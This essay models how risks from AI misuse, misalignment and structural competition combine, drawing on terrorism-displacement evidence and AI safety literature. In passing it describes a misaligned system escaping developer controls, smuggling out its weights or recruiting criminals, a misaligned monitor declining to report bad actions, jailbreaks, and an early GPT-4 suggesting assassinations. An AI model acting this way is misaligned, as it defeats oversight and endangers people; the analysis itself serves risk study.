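Ord also notes that the effect is very small when every risk is close to zero. A 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum was about how close to zero the risks have to be. It took place beneath a post in which the philosopher Adam Elga described experiments on how people divide money between independent risks. In one of Elga's examples, the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%. Raising the first by five points, to 9%, lifts overall survival from 1.6% to 3.6%, while raising the second by forty points, to 80%, lifts it only to 3.2%.

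Vasco Grilo replied that the world is nothing like this. The post's main example had three risks of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leave a survival chance of less than 0.1%, whereas he put the chance of avoiding human extinction in the near term close to 100%. He then worked out the general case for two independent risks, r₁ and r₂. If they change by Δr₁ and Δr₂, the probability of surviving both changes by

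ΔS = −(1 − r₂)Δr₁ − (1 − r₁)Δr₂ + Δr₁Δr₂.

For small changes the last term is negligible. If both risks are 10% or less, 1 − r₁ and 1 − r₂ are close to 1, so the gain is roughly the sum of the two reductions. Grilo concluded that a funder can consider each risk separately and look for the largest reduction in risk per dollar, though he set aside diminishing returns to spending on each risk.

In reply, Elga calculated that an equal small gain is worth s₂/s₁ times as much on the weaker of two independent routes (strength s₁) as on the stronger (strength s₂). The gain on the weaker route is worth 10% more at strengths of 90% and 99%, and about 24% more at 80% and 99%. He agreed that the difference is modest above 90%. That is a reasonable reading of the arithmetic, since costs can easily differ between projects by far more than 10%.

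Whether AI falls on the safe side of Grilo's threshold is less clear. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10, right at the threshold, and says any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, could not work out which dangers the figure covers. It might include people misusing an obedient system, or structural harms such as a destabilised nuclear balance, or neither. If 1 in 10 covers every route together, each route is safer than 90% and the risks nearly add, provided they are independent. If it covers misalignment alone, and the true figure is at the upper end of Ord's range, the misalignment route would have a strength of about 0.7, and each percentage point of safety gained on an independent misuse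 route would add 0.7 of a point to overall safety. That discount is noticeable, but a moderately cheaper project could make up for it.

### When rare failures share a cause

Both men multiply the strengths, which is correct only if the routes fail independently. They had no reason to question this assumption because the experiments stipulated it, but real routes may not be independent.

With Elga's strengths of 0.99 and 0.90, multiplying gives an overlap of 10% and a return on the strong route of 0.9. But the strong route's 1% risk might come entirely from some breakdown, perhaps in relations between governments, that would also defeat the weak route. Every future that the strong route ruins would then be lost anyway, so the return on the strong route would be zero. The risk from each route is the same in both cases, and overall survival rises only from 0.891 to 0.90, because the Fréchet–Hoeffding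 bounds are one point apart when the strong route fails so rarely. Small risks therefore confine overall survival to a narrow range but allow the return on the strong route to be anything from 0 to 1.

Assuming independence has also been a problem in other research on risk. Keeney proved in 1980 that if each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, sharing risk equally always conflicts with avoiding disasters that kill many people at once. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017) extends his result to correlated risks, arguing that the independence assumption limits its relevance to real catastrophes.

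A shared cause also makes the choice of project matter more. Suppose that each of two routes fails in ten futures out of a hundred, eight of them through a shared cause that defeats both routes and two through causes of its own. Twelve futures are ruined in all, so overall survival is 0.88, compared with 0.81 if the routes were independent. Each route has an overlap of 80%, which suggests a return of 0.2. Yet no single project need have that return:

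- A project that removes one of a route's own causes saves a future that nothing else threatens, so its return is 1.
- A project that protects one route against the shared cause, and leaves the other route exposed, has a return of 0.
- If someone removes part of the shared cause itself, both routes gain strength at once, and overall survival rises by a full point for every point removed.

Two groups could each report raising the probability of avoiding catastrophe through the same route from 0.90 to 0.91, even if one group's work had made nobody safer.

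The Clayton formula handles this badly because, for any fixed σ above zero, it makes the overlap shrink as failures become rare. With σ = 0.5, the overlap on the strong route is 63% at strengths of 0.9 and 0.6 but only about 19% at 0.99 and 0.90, so the formula would mostly support Grilo. But a shared cause does not shrink just because people deal with other problems. If developers and governments first remove the causes of failure specific to each route, the two routes in the example each rise from 0.90 to 0.92, overall survival rises from 0.88 to 0.92, and every remaining failure is shared. The overlap therefore rises from 80% to 100%, which is exactly the weakest-link form, whereas a σ fitted to the starting figures would have predicted a fall to about 75%.

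## Does an adversary who picks the weakest route make it a strict weakest link?

A terrorist, and perhaps a misaligned AI system, can look for the weakest route, whereas the sea presses on a whole line of dykes at once. This suggests a simple argument for the weakest-link form, that an adversary will find the weak route however strong the others are. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how much the adversary knows, how many attempts it gets and which routes it can reach.

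### Three ways to test two routes

So far, a route's strength has included the chance that nothing ever tests it. To study adversaries, this section separates that chance from the chance that the route holds *if something tests it*. Here, 0.9 and 0.6 are the routes' chances of holding if tested, and a return is the gain in overall survival from a small increase in one of those chances.

If separate, independent dangers test both routes, overall survival is 0.54, as in the product form.

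Now suppose that only one danger arises, and it is equally likely to come by either route. Overall survival is the average of the two figures, 0.75. This exceeds 0.60 because the danger avoids the weak route half the time. An extra point on either route adds half a point to the total, as in the additive form.

Finally, suppose that an informed adversary gets one attempt and makes it on the weaker route. Overall survival is 0.60 whether the strong route holds 90% or 99.9% of the time, which is the weakest-link form. Strengthening the strong route doesn't help because the adversary never attempts it, so this result doesn't require the two routes' failures to overlap.

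Economists who model terrorism usually assume an adversary of this last sort. In the game models that *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes, the government chooses its defences first, and the terrorists plan their attacks in response. Sandler (2003) writes in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* that terrorist networks probe for the government with the weakest defence and send their best team there. He adds that a society has to protect itself everywhere, while terrorists can concentrate on a single vulnerable point. The bomb that damaged the World Trade Center in 1993 cost $400 to make and caused $550 million in damage.

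### An adversary who knows something

Few adversaries know every defence. Suppose that one identifies the weaker route with probability *q* and otherwise picks at random. With *s* and *w* for the chances that the strong and weak routes hold, overall survival is

S = q × w + (1 − q) × (s + w)/2.

Collecting the terms gives

S = ((1 − q)/2) × s + ((1 + q)/2) × w.

The return on the strong route is therefore (1 − q)/2 and the return on the weak one is (1 + q)/2.

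| q | Overall survival | Return on the strong route | Return on the weak route | Strong relative to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.713 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.630 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 1 (fully informed) | 0.600 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row between the first and last is a weaker-link form. At q = 0.5, the adversary picks the weaker route three times in four, which gives the simple ranking rule that fell outside the constant-elasticity family.

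Hiding which route is weak also protects against the adversary. Reducing q from 1, where the adversary is fully informed, to 0 raises overall survival from 0.60 to 0.75, as much as raising the weak route's survival to 0.75 would.

A constant q is unrealistic when the routes are nearly equal, since a small difference is hard to spot. Suppose instead that q is twice the gap between the routes. When the routes are at 0.9 and 0.6, q is 0.6 and overall survival is 0.66. If the strong route improves to 0.95, q rises to 0.7 and overall survival falls to about 0.65, because the wider gap is easier to see and the adversary chooses the weak route more often. This rule for q is only an illustration, but the effect can occur whenever a wider gap makes the weak route easier to find. Neither the weakest-link form nor any of the weaker-link forms in the table allows for it.

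### A second attempt

An adversary who fails may be able to try again. Sandler recounts that after the 1984 Brighton bombing narrowly failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, the IRA wrote that "we have only to be lucky once".

Suppose that the informed adversary tries the weak route and, if it holds, moves on to the strong one. The probability of catastrophe is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, so overall survival is 0.54, the same as when independent dangers test both routes. Knowing which route is weaker no longer helps the adversary, because it will try both anyway. If a failed adversary gets its second attempt only with probability *r*, then

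S = w × (1 − r × (1 − s)),

and the return on the strong route is r × w, or 0.6r. It climbs from 0, when there is only one attempt, to 0.6, when a second is certain. A state that fails quietly probably has an r near 1, whereas for a lone attacker who gets caught it is close to 0.

This result assumes that a route that has held once will keep holding. If each attempt is instead independent, with the same odds every time, the adversary should attack only the weak route. Two attempts there leave a survival chance of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, compared with 0.54 after one attempt on each route. More work on the strong route then again adds no safety, and the overall risk is higher than under the original assumption.

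Real adversaries probably fall somewhere between, and keep trying the weak route until they have failed often enough to believe the strong one offers better odds. Sandler describes both responses to airport security. Some attackers tried to get past metal detectors with plastic guns and bottles of flammable liquid, and others switched to different kinds of attack.

### What terrorists did after 1973

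US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Before then, hijackers seized more than 16 aircraft a quarter worldwide. The detectors quickly made one method of attack much harder and left the others unchanged, so they provide an unusually good test of whether attackers switch methods.

In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist Walter Enders compares terrorist groups to firms that economise on scarce resources, and he expected them to turn to similar kinds of attack when one kind takes more resources. Enders and Sandler (1993) tested this idea in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using quarterly counts of transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression with intervention analysis, which predicts the number of attacks of each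 type from the recent numbers of every type, then estimates how far each series shifted when a policy began. Studying hijackings alone would make metal detectors look like a plain success, because it would miss any shift to other kinds of attack.

Sandler estimates that after the detectors arrived there were 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve aircraft and 7 more assassinations. Similarly, after the US fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but attackers assassinated more diplomats and military staff outside the secured compounds.

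Other studies of airport security in the 1970s found the same pattern. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices, reports pooled results from five of them. Tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings and about 7 more attacks of other kinds per period, and the combined effect was not statistically significant. Four of the five used data from between 1968 and 1988, so their results may not apply to airports today.

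This is good evidence that some attackers switch targets, but it does not show a strict weakest link. If it were one, every attacker would converge on the easiest method, whereas terrorists used several methods both before and after 1973. Enders and Sandler also found that some types of attack rise and fall together. For example, diplomatic incidents fell along with hijackings when the detectors came in. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) looks only at groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors, and so had the most reason to switch. Some attacks moved to other methods and targets, while in other cases the protection seems to have spread to things that the detectors did not guard. None of these studies measures each method's chance of success, so their numbers cannot be used to estimate q.

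Sandler judges that the attackers who switched moved towards events more harmful to society than the ones they gave up, an effect the three simple cases leave out. An adversary who wants a catastrophe chooses the route most likely to produce one, and strengthening any route can't help such an adversary. But many malicious people want money or publicity and pick whatever is cheapest. Suppose the cheapest route holds 90% of the time. If strengthening it further makes it too expensive, and the attackers move to a route that holds only 60% of the time, overall survival falls from 90% to 60%.

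### Who could choose between the routes to AI catastrophe?

Hijackings and assassinations correspond to different methods within the misuse route, so the evidence bears most directly on how the overall defense against misuse depends on individual safeguards. If an AI developer blocks help with pathogens but not with cyberattacks, some malicious users will turn to cyberattacks, and the overall defense will be little stronger than its weakest safeguard. Whether anyone can switch between misuse, misalignment and structural risk is a separate question.

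In structural risk, no adversary chooses a target. Competition may push companies to drop human review, but that pressure doesn't depend on whether criminals have found an easier route, and it doesn't shift elsewhere when one company improves its safeguards.

Malicious people can pick the weakest route, but mostly among ways of misusing AI. A hostile employee might instead attack the defences against misalignment by tampering with a system's training so that it pursues harmful aims. Few people are in a position to do this, and a group that wants to build a weapon has little reason to try.

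A misaligned AI system is the best candidate for an adversary that chooses across routes. It might attack its developer's controls directly, or recruit a criminal, as in Shah and colleagues' example of a system smuggling out its own weights. If competition was already leading companies to remove human review, it could wait. A system that can do all of these would have good reason to pick the easiest.

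Even so, alignment is not one of the links that such a system chooses among, because alignment determines whether the adversary exists at all. Suppose, for illustration, that a system is aligned with probability 0.9. If it is misaligned, it makes one attempt, either against the developer's controls, which hold with probability 0.8, or through recruited people, whom other defences stop with probability 0.6. It picks the second, so this route's strength is

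0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96.

Better controls add nothing, as in a strict weakest link. Raising the defences against recruits from 0.6 to 0.65 adds half a percentage point, and raising the chance of alignment from 0.9 to 0.95 adds two. Sandler similarly thinks that policies that cut terrorists' resources are particularly effective, because they should reduce attacks of every kind.

The example also shows that defences against misuse can protect against misalignment. A laboratory supplier that checks its customers obstructs a criminal acting for an AI system as well as one acting for himself. The checks protect against misalignment only because a misaligned system can choose to work through people.

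### Separate adversaries

The main objection to treating the three routes as a strict weakest link is that no single adversary chooses among all of them. Malicious users attack the safeguards against misuse however good alignment is, and a terrorist attempt does not stop a misaligned system from acting. Each adversary may pick the weakest point within its reach, but the routes are still tested separately.

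Suppose malicious users can choose between two methods, which safeguards stop with probabilities 0.95 and 0.6, and a misaligned system can choose between two ways of escaping control, which fail with probabilities 0.97 and 0.9. Each adversary picks the option most likely to succeed, so misuse is prevented with probability 0.6 and escape with probability 0.9. If the two attempts are independent, overall survival is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The weakest-link form therefore applies within each route, and the product form applies across routes. A small increase in the probability that the easier escape fails raises overall survival by 0.6 times that increase, while making the harder escape more likely to fail has no effect.

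The objection is weaker to the extent that one adversary can reach both routes. Let *u* be the share of futures in which a single informed adversary makes one attempt on whichever route is weaker and nobody else attacks. In the remaining futures, separate adversaries attack each route. The return on the strong route is then (1 − u) × 0.6, which falls below 0.1 only if u exceeds five sixths.

A share that large is hard to defend when misalignment is the strong route. If alignment fails in only one future in ten, a misaligned system can be the adversary at most that often. With u at 0.1, the return on the strong route is still 0.54, and criminals still attack in the futures where alignment fails. The argument from an all-seeing adversary is more plausible when misuse is the strong route and misalignment the weak one, because misaligned systems would then be common. But such a system would mostly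 not need criminals, and further work against misuse would do little to stop it.

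## Does strength against misalignment make up for weakness against misuse?

Criminals and misaligned AI systems mostly act separately, so a good defence against one leaves the danger from the other in place. But alignment work changes the system a criminal would want to use, which could make misuse easier or harder. Both defences may also fail for the same reason, for example because AI systems have become very good at breaking into computers.

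### The case that alignment helps misusers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present the problem as a dilemma. They imagine an AGI that pursues goals and far outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work, a more demanding definition than Google DeepMind's. If this system is misaligned, it may disempower humanity, but if it is aligned, it will faithfully serve its operators, some of whom may use it to dominate everyone else.

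The fear of a misaligned system rests on the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system would have a reason to seek them. Sharadin objects that extreme power rarely serves a goal better than moderate power does, and that seizing it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a vastly superior system. They add that extra resources keep helping with an open-ended goal such as "maximize pleasure", though not with a limited one such as "have fun tonight".

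Other critics expect AGI to act from many habits, each triggered by particular situations, rather than from one overriding goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think such a system would probably still be able to plan, and training could favour power-seeking habits because they are useful. They claim only that the takeover argument is credible, not that it is established. They also accept that systems that have limited goals or do little planning may pose less risk.

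Simon Friederich argues that a completely aligned AGI could be dangerous because, by definition, it tries to do whatever its operators want. A small group with a near-monopoly on such systems could therefore hold far more power than any existing technology gives anyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whom the system is aligned with. If it serves the interests of everyone who matters morally, there is no one left for it to disregard. So alignment does not by definition raise the risk of misuse, and whether it does in practice is an empirical question.

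### Counting the harm once

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that people can't carry out elaborate plans with an AGI they do not control. If that is strictly true, a takeover and a misuse catastrophe never happen in the same future, because a takeover needs a misaligned system and misuse needs an aligned one. The overlap between the two risks is then zero, as in the additive form. But every gain in alignment also creates new opportunities for misuse.

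Let *a* be the probability that the system is aligned, *t* the probability that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe, and *m* the probability that people use an aligned system to cause one. Overall survival is

S = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)(1 − t).

A small increase in *a* changes S by t − m times that increase, so more alignment helps whenever a misaligned system is more dangerous than an aligned one in human hands.

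Suppose that a misaligned system is certain to cause a catastrophe (*t* = 1), that *a* is 0.9 and that *m* is 0.4. Out of 100 possible futures, 10 end in takeover, 36 end in catastrophic misuse, and 54 avoid both. If further work raises *a* to 0.95, five more futures avoid takeover, but two of those end in catastrophic misuse, for a net gain of three.

The product form gives the same totals of 0.54 and 0.57. The additive form with a harmful spillover and the product form with no spillover describe the same situation, as long as 0.6 is the chance of avoiding misuse *when the system is aligned*. Anyone who multiplies the strengths and then subtracts more because aligned systems are easier to control counts the same harm twice.

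Better alignment can lower overall survival if misaligned systems are not very dangerous. If *t* is 0.3, perhaps because developers contain their systems well, and *m* is still 0.4, raising *a* from 0.9 to 0.95 lowers it by half a percentage point. The assumption that both catastrophes can't happen in the same future may also be too strict. Alignment comes in degrees, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, and a partly aligned system might be obedient enough to be used for one catastrophic act of misuse while still posing a risk of takeover.

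The product form does not already account for the objection that alignment techniques raise *m* itself by giving people better tools for making a system cause harm.

### What each technique does for a misuser

How much a technique helps misusers depends largely on who can apply it. Representation engineering, for example, inserts patterns into a neural network's internal activity to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power. The same method can make it less honest. But it requires access to the model's internals, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that for now only the model's developers can use it, unless they publish the weights or somebody steals them.

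Developers much more commonly train models on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers usually aim for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to someone who wants dangerous information. Harmlessness counteracts this, but people regularly get round it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. A small amount of further training can also remove it.

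In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model supplies the feedback instead of people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that its inventors acknowledged the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". The two also worry about corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it, because a system that accepts correction from its developer may accept new goals from whoever takes the developer's place.

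Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, view the same techniques more favourably because they define alignment as acting in the way the *developer* intended. Most developers do not want their chatbots to help build a bioweapon, so a chatbot that is better aligned with its developer is more likely to refuse a user who asks for that help. On this definition, alignment protects against misuse by users but not against misuse by the developer, which Guest and colleagues call the "bad principal problem".

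Guest and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-4. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible to users, then trained it further to be more harmless. Between the two rounds, a tester played a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, and the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. This version was in some sense well aligned with its user, but Guest and colleagues conclude that releasing it, which nobody suggests OpenAI ever meant to do, would have increased the risk of misuse.

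The same training method can make misuse easier or harder. Training for helpfulness alone makes it easier, while training a model to follow a well-meaning developer's limits makes misuse by outsiders harder.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some kinds of safety work need not make misuse easier. Their leading candidate among current techniques is robustness research, because it aims to make a model's existing behaviour more stable, not to change it. Robustness could increase the risk from misalignment, however, because a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect. They also suggest building systems with limited goals, aligning systems with a very inclusive group, and pursuing what they call worst-case AI safety, which seeks ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over a system's behaviour.

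Their assessment covers only a few techniques and does not measure how much any of them raises the probability of a misuse catastrophe. They call the matter necessarily speculative. They do not conclude that people should give up on alignment, because even an unavoidable increase in misuse risk might be smaller than the reduction in takeover risk.

### A well-aligned model that still needs safeguards

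A case from 2026 suggests that very good alignment is not enough to protect against misuse, even if alignment with a responsible developer makes a model refuse harmful requests. In June, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for a model with two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The summary first described the model's alignment risk as "low", and Anthropic later corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the card.

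In the same card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known weapons but not as having crossed its threshold for novel ones, and calls this judgement much less clear than it was for earlier models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung had cited two studies of older models, which found that access to a language model made no significant difference to people's plans for a biological attack.

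These two statements show that a developer can judge a model's alignment risk to be very low and still regard the model as dangerous in the wrong hands. But they do not compare strength against misalignment with strength against misuse. Alignment risk concerns the model's own conduct, whereas the remark about threat actors describes what the model could do for them with its protections removed. A fair estimate of strength against misuse would have to include the safeguards and the obstacles an attacker faces outside the AI system.

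Anthropic's automated tests found a low overall level of misaligned behaviour in the model. The tests counted cooperating with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour, along with deception, so the low score partly reflects reluctance to help misusers. Anthropic still did not think this was enough for a general release. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company's warning that, without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "to cause serious damage".

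Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards. Because they share a model, Anthropic expects them to be similarly aligned, so any difference in how easily people can misuse them comes mainly from the safeguards. All of these judgements are the company's assessments of its own product, though they fit the view that good alignment helps protect against misuse but is not enough on its own.

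### Safeguards that protect both routes

Some safeguards a developer adds around a model guard against both misuse and misaligned systems. Shah and colleagues describe several kinds of protection used for both purposes, sometimes in quite different forms.

| Protection | Against people who misuse a system | Against a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detect users who try to reach dangerous capabilities | Detect suspicious actions by the system |
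| Access limits | Open dangerous capabilities only to vetted users | Give the system only the permissions that its task needs |
| Security of model weights | Stop thieves from copying the model | Stop the model from copying itself elsewhere |
| Adversarial training | Teach the model to withstand jailbreaks | Teach the model to behave well on inputs that cause failures |
| Faster software repair | Fix flaws before attackers exploit them | Fix flaws before the system exploits them |
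| Training to refuse harmful requests | Make the model decline to help | No role stated |

The overlap is greatest in security. Shah and colleagues would treat an AI system as an untrusted insider and apply the same principles that protect model weights from people. One is "least privilege", which gives each person only the access they need and only for as long as they need it. AI systems can work under much tighter limits than employees. A coding system, for example, might be allowed to read the whole internet but write only to a short list of sites.

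A project of this kind can be worth much more than its effect on one route suggests. Suppose that better security raises strength against misalignment from 0.9 to 0.92 and strength against misuse from 0.6 to 0.64. If the strengths multiply, overall survival rises from 0.54 to about 0.589, a gain of about 4.9 percentage points. A funder who counted only the effect on misalignment would estimate a gain of 1.2 points.

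Monitoring for misuse and monitoring for misalignment only partly overlap. To catch misuse, a developer looks at a user's requests, previous conversations and sometimes identity. To catch misalignment, the developer looks at what the AI system does, and may replace a suspicious action with a safer one or send the case for an audit. A monitor that is good at detecting malicious customers may miss a model that writes subtly harmful code for an honest customer.

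The two kinds of monitoring may also fail together. Developers increasingly want AI systems to do the monitoring because there is too much activity for people to review. Shah and colleagues warn that a monitoring system might itself be misaligned and choose not to report a bad action. Their warning is about systems that monitor other AI systems, but a misaligned monitor could also let a malicious user through. To that extent, alignment work also strengthens the defences against misuse.

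Refusal training is the safeguard least shared between misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues place it on the misuse side and cite evidence that much of its effect comes from changing only the first few words of a model's response. A misaligned system that starts a harmful project of its own has also received no harmful request to refuse.

Blocks on particular tasks might do more. Claude Fable 5.1, the form of a later model that Anthropic offers for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Such a block could also obstruct a misaligned model that attempted one of those tasks, if the block covers the model's own actions and does not depend on recognising a suspicious user.

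Even when the same safeguard addresses both misalignment and misuse, it can reduce one risk more than the other. A developer that secures its own model prevents that model from escaping, whatever other companies do. But Shah and colleagues point out that a malicious user can switch to a less secure system from another developer. The safeguard's benefit against misuse therefore depends on how many developers adopt it.

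### One capability that feeds both dangers

The same ability can make an AI system more dangerous through both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues mention that the Big Sleep team used Google's Gemini model to demonstrate a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program. A criminal could use a system that finds such flaws to attack other people's computers, and a misaligned system could use the same skill to break out of the computers it runs on.

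Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests of skills such as writing programs that exploit software flaws, while its level of misaligned behaviour was about the same. A malicious user could therefore do more harm with Mythos 5, as could any misbehaviour by the model itself.

Uncertainty about whether a capability will arrive makes the two routes more likely to fail together, because both are safe if it never arrives and all failures occur in the futures where it does. Suppose the capability arrives with probability *k*, neither route can fail without it, and the two fail independently once it exists. To keep the overall strengths at 0.9 against misalignment and 0.6 against misuse, misalignment must lead to catastrophe in 0.1/*k* of the futures with the capability, and misuse in 0.4/*k*.

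If k is 0.5, those shares are one in five and four in five. In futures where misalignment leads to catastrophe, misuse would have done so anyway four times out of five, compared with two out of five if the routes were independent. The return on further work against misalignment is 1 − 0.4/k, and against misuse it is 1 − 0.1/k, provided the work prevents failures evenly across the futures with the capability.

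The table gives results for four values of k. The last column shows the σ that would produce the same relative return in the constant-elasticity form.

| k | Overlap for the strong route | Overall survival | Return on the strong route | Return on the weak route | Strong relative to weak | Matching σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
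| 0.5 | 80% | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

If a capability is certain to appear (k = 1), the two routes are independent again, however dangerous the capability is. Hacking skill helps both criminals and misaligned systems, but this increases the overlap between the routes only if there is real doubt about whether the skill will reach a catastrophic level.

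That doubt is shrinking in cybersecurity, where Anthropic already warns of serious damage, though serious damage is well short of a global catastrophe. There is more room for doubt about novel biological weapons, given how unsure Anthropic was about its own threshold. For someone who thinks the chance that catastrophic capabilities arrive is 70% or more, this consideration alone does not justify a σ below about 0.58 for routes at 0.9 and 0.6.

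Other shared causes may vary more from one future to another. A developer with poor security might lose its model to thieves and also fail to contain it. Competitive pressure could lead several developers to neglect protection against both misuse and misalignment. These causes could lower σ, but the evidence on spillovers and on Anthropic's models doesn't show by how much.

Both routes depend on the same capability, so work on that capability improves safety on both. In the example with k at 0.5, reducing k to 0.4 without changing the danger in the futures where the capability remains would raise survival on the misalignment route from 0.9 to 0.92 and on the misuse route from 0.6 to 0.68. Overall survival would rise from 0.58 to about 0.66. Capability suppression, which tries to remove a dangerous ability from a model, is one way to attempt this. Shah and colleagues say that completely removing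 such an ability remains technically elusive and might damage too many beneficial uses.

### How far alignment can offset weak protection against misuse

The most defensible σ for these two routes is somewhat below 1, perhaps between 0.6 and 1 at the illustrative strengths. The dilemma supports the top of that range because it reduces to the product form (σ = 1) if a misaligned system would certainly cause a catastrophe. Shared causes lower σ. Within the range, each point gained against misalignment adds roughly 0.4 to 0.6 of a point to overall survival. That gain is worthwhile, but it comes from reducing takeover risk and leaves strength against misuse at 0.6.

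Spillovers could easily outweigh differences within that range. At σ = 1, a loss of two thirds of a point on the misuse route cancels a one-point gain against misalignment, and at σ = 0.58 a loss of half a point is enough. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give good reasons to expect some loss on the misuse route from techniques that make a system more obedient to whoever controls it, especially where outsiders can retrain the model or obtain its weights. They give no reason to think that this loss is typically as large as half a point for each point gained.

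Weight security, limits on what AI systems can do, robustness to hostile inputs, and alignment of the systems that developers use as monitors are more likely to protect against misuse as well as misalignment. Training a model to follow a responsible developer's limits should also help, as long as users cannot easily remove that training. Refusal training directly strengthens protection against misuse but does little against misalignment.

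Good security also concentrates control. If outsiders cannot copy or retrain a model, only its developer and anyone able to coerce the developer, such as a government, can still misuse it. Alignment does not protect against them, because a system aligned with its developer will help the developer. Guest and colleagues recommend that governments stop malicious actors from building very capable systems, for instance by blocking their access to large computing clusters. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want safety evaluations to cover misuse by a model's own designers, and they suggest mandatory pre-release risk assessments by outside parties with extensive access to the system. They expect such assessments to reduce the risk of misuse without raising the risk of takeover.

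## Can strength elsewhere make up for structural weakness?

The outside assessments that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend work only if some government can make every serious developer submit to them. Developers have reasons to resist, and so do governments that want their own companies to win. These pressures belong to the structural route, which fits the formulas less neatly than misalignment and misuse do because it causes much of its harm through them.

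### A route or a cause?

Some writers would not count structure as a separate route. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a forum post that draws on earlier work by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author treat it mainly as a way of looking at any risk, by asking which incentives push even competent, well-meaning people towards harmful actions. They compare this to preventing avalanches by looking at how steep the hiking trails are, instead of trying to stop every hiker who might set one off.

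One of their examples is a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber car. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious beside its competitors, so rivalry helped to cause what could be called an accident. On this view, any risk can have structural causes, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. It is more useful to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk.

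Suppose, for illustration, that companies and governments end up in an unrestrained race in 30% of futures and compete more calmly in the rest. The race makes them careless about both alignment and misuse, but within each kind of future, the two dangers are independent.

| | Calm (70% of futures) | Race (30% of futures) | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength against misalignment | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
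| Strength against misuse | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Chance of surviving both | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

Adding structure as a third route with a strength of 0.7 and multiplying the three strengths would give 0.38, but that counts the harm from racing twice, because the race has already lowered the other two strengths. Preventing the race would raise overall survival from 0.56 to 0.69, while perfect alignment in every future would raise it only to 0.60.

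The race also limits what alignment work can achieve. It accounts for 72% of the futures that misalignment ruins, so a technique that companies adopt only when they are not racing can prevent at most 28% of misalignment failures. Each point of strength the technique adds still raises overall survival by 0.72 of a point, because misuse is rarer in futures without a race. Structural weakness can therefore greatly reduce how many points alignment work can gain without reducing the value of each point.

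Some structural harm does not depend on the other routes, though. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* includes cases that need neither malice nor incompetence, such as the gradual handover of control that competition can cause. Such harm could happen even if every system did what its developers intended and nobody misused one, so it is a separate route.

If a fifth of the futures that survive misalignment and misuse end in structural catastrophe, overall survival in the example falls from 0.56 to about 0.45, and every gain on the other two routes raises overall survival by a fifth less than before. Even perfect protection against misalignment and misuse would leave overall survival at 0.8, unless that work also strengthened the structural route.

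### When every system does as it is told

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control even if no AI system ever rebels. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In the US, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

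If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, people are no longer needed, and much of the pressure to treat them well disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that relies on taxes from AI profits to a rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention.

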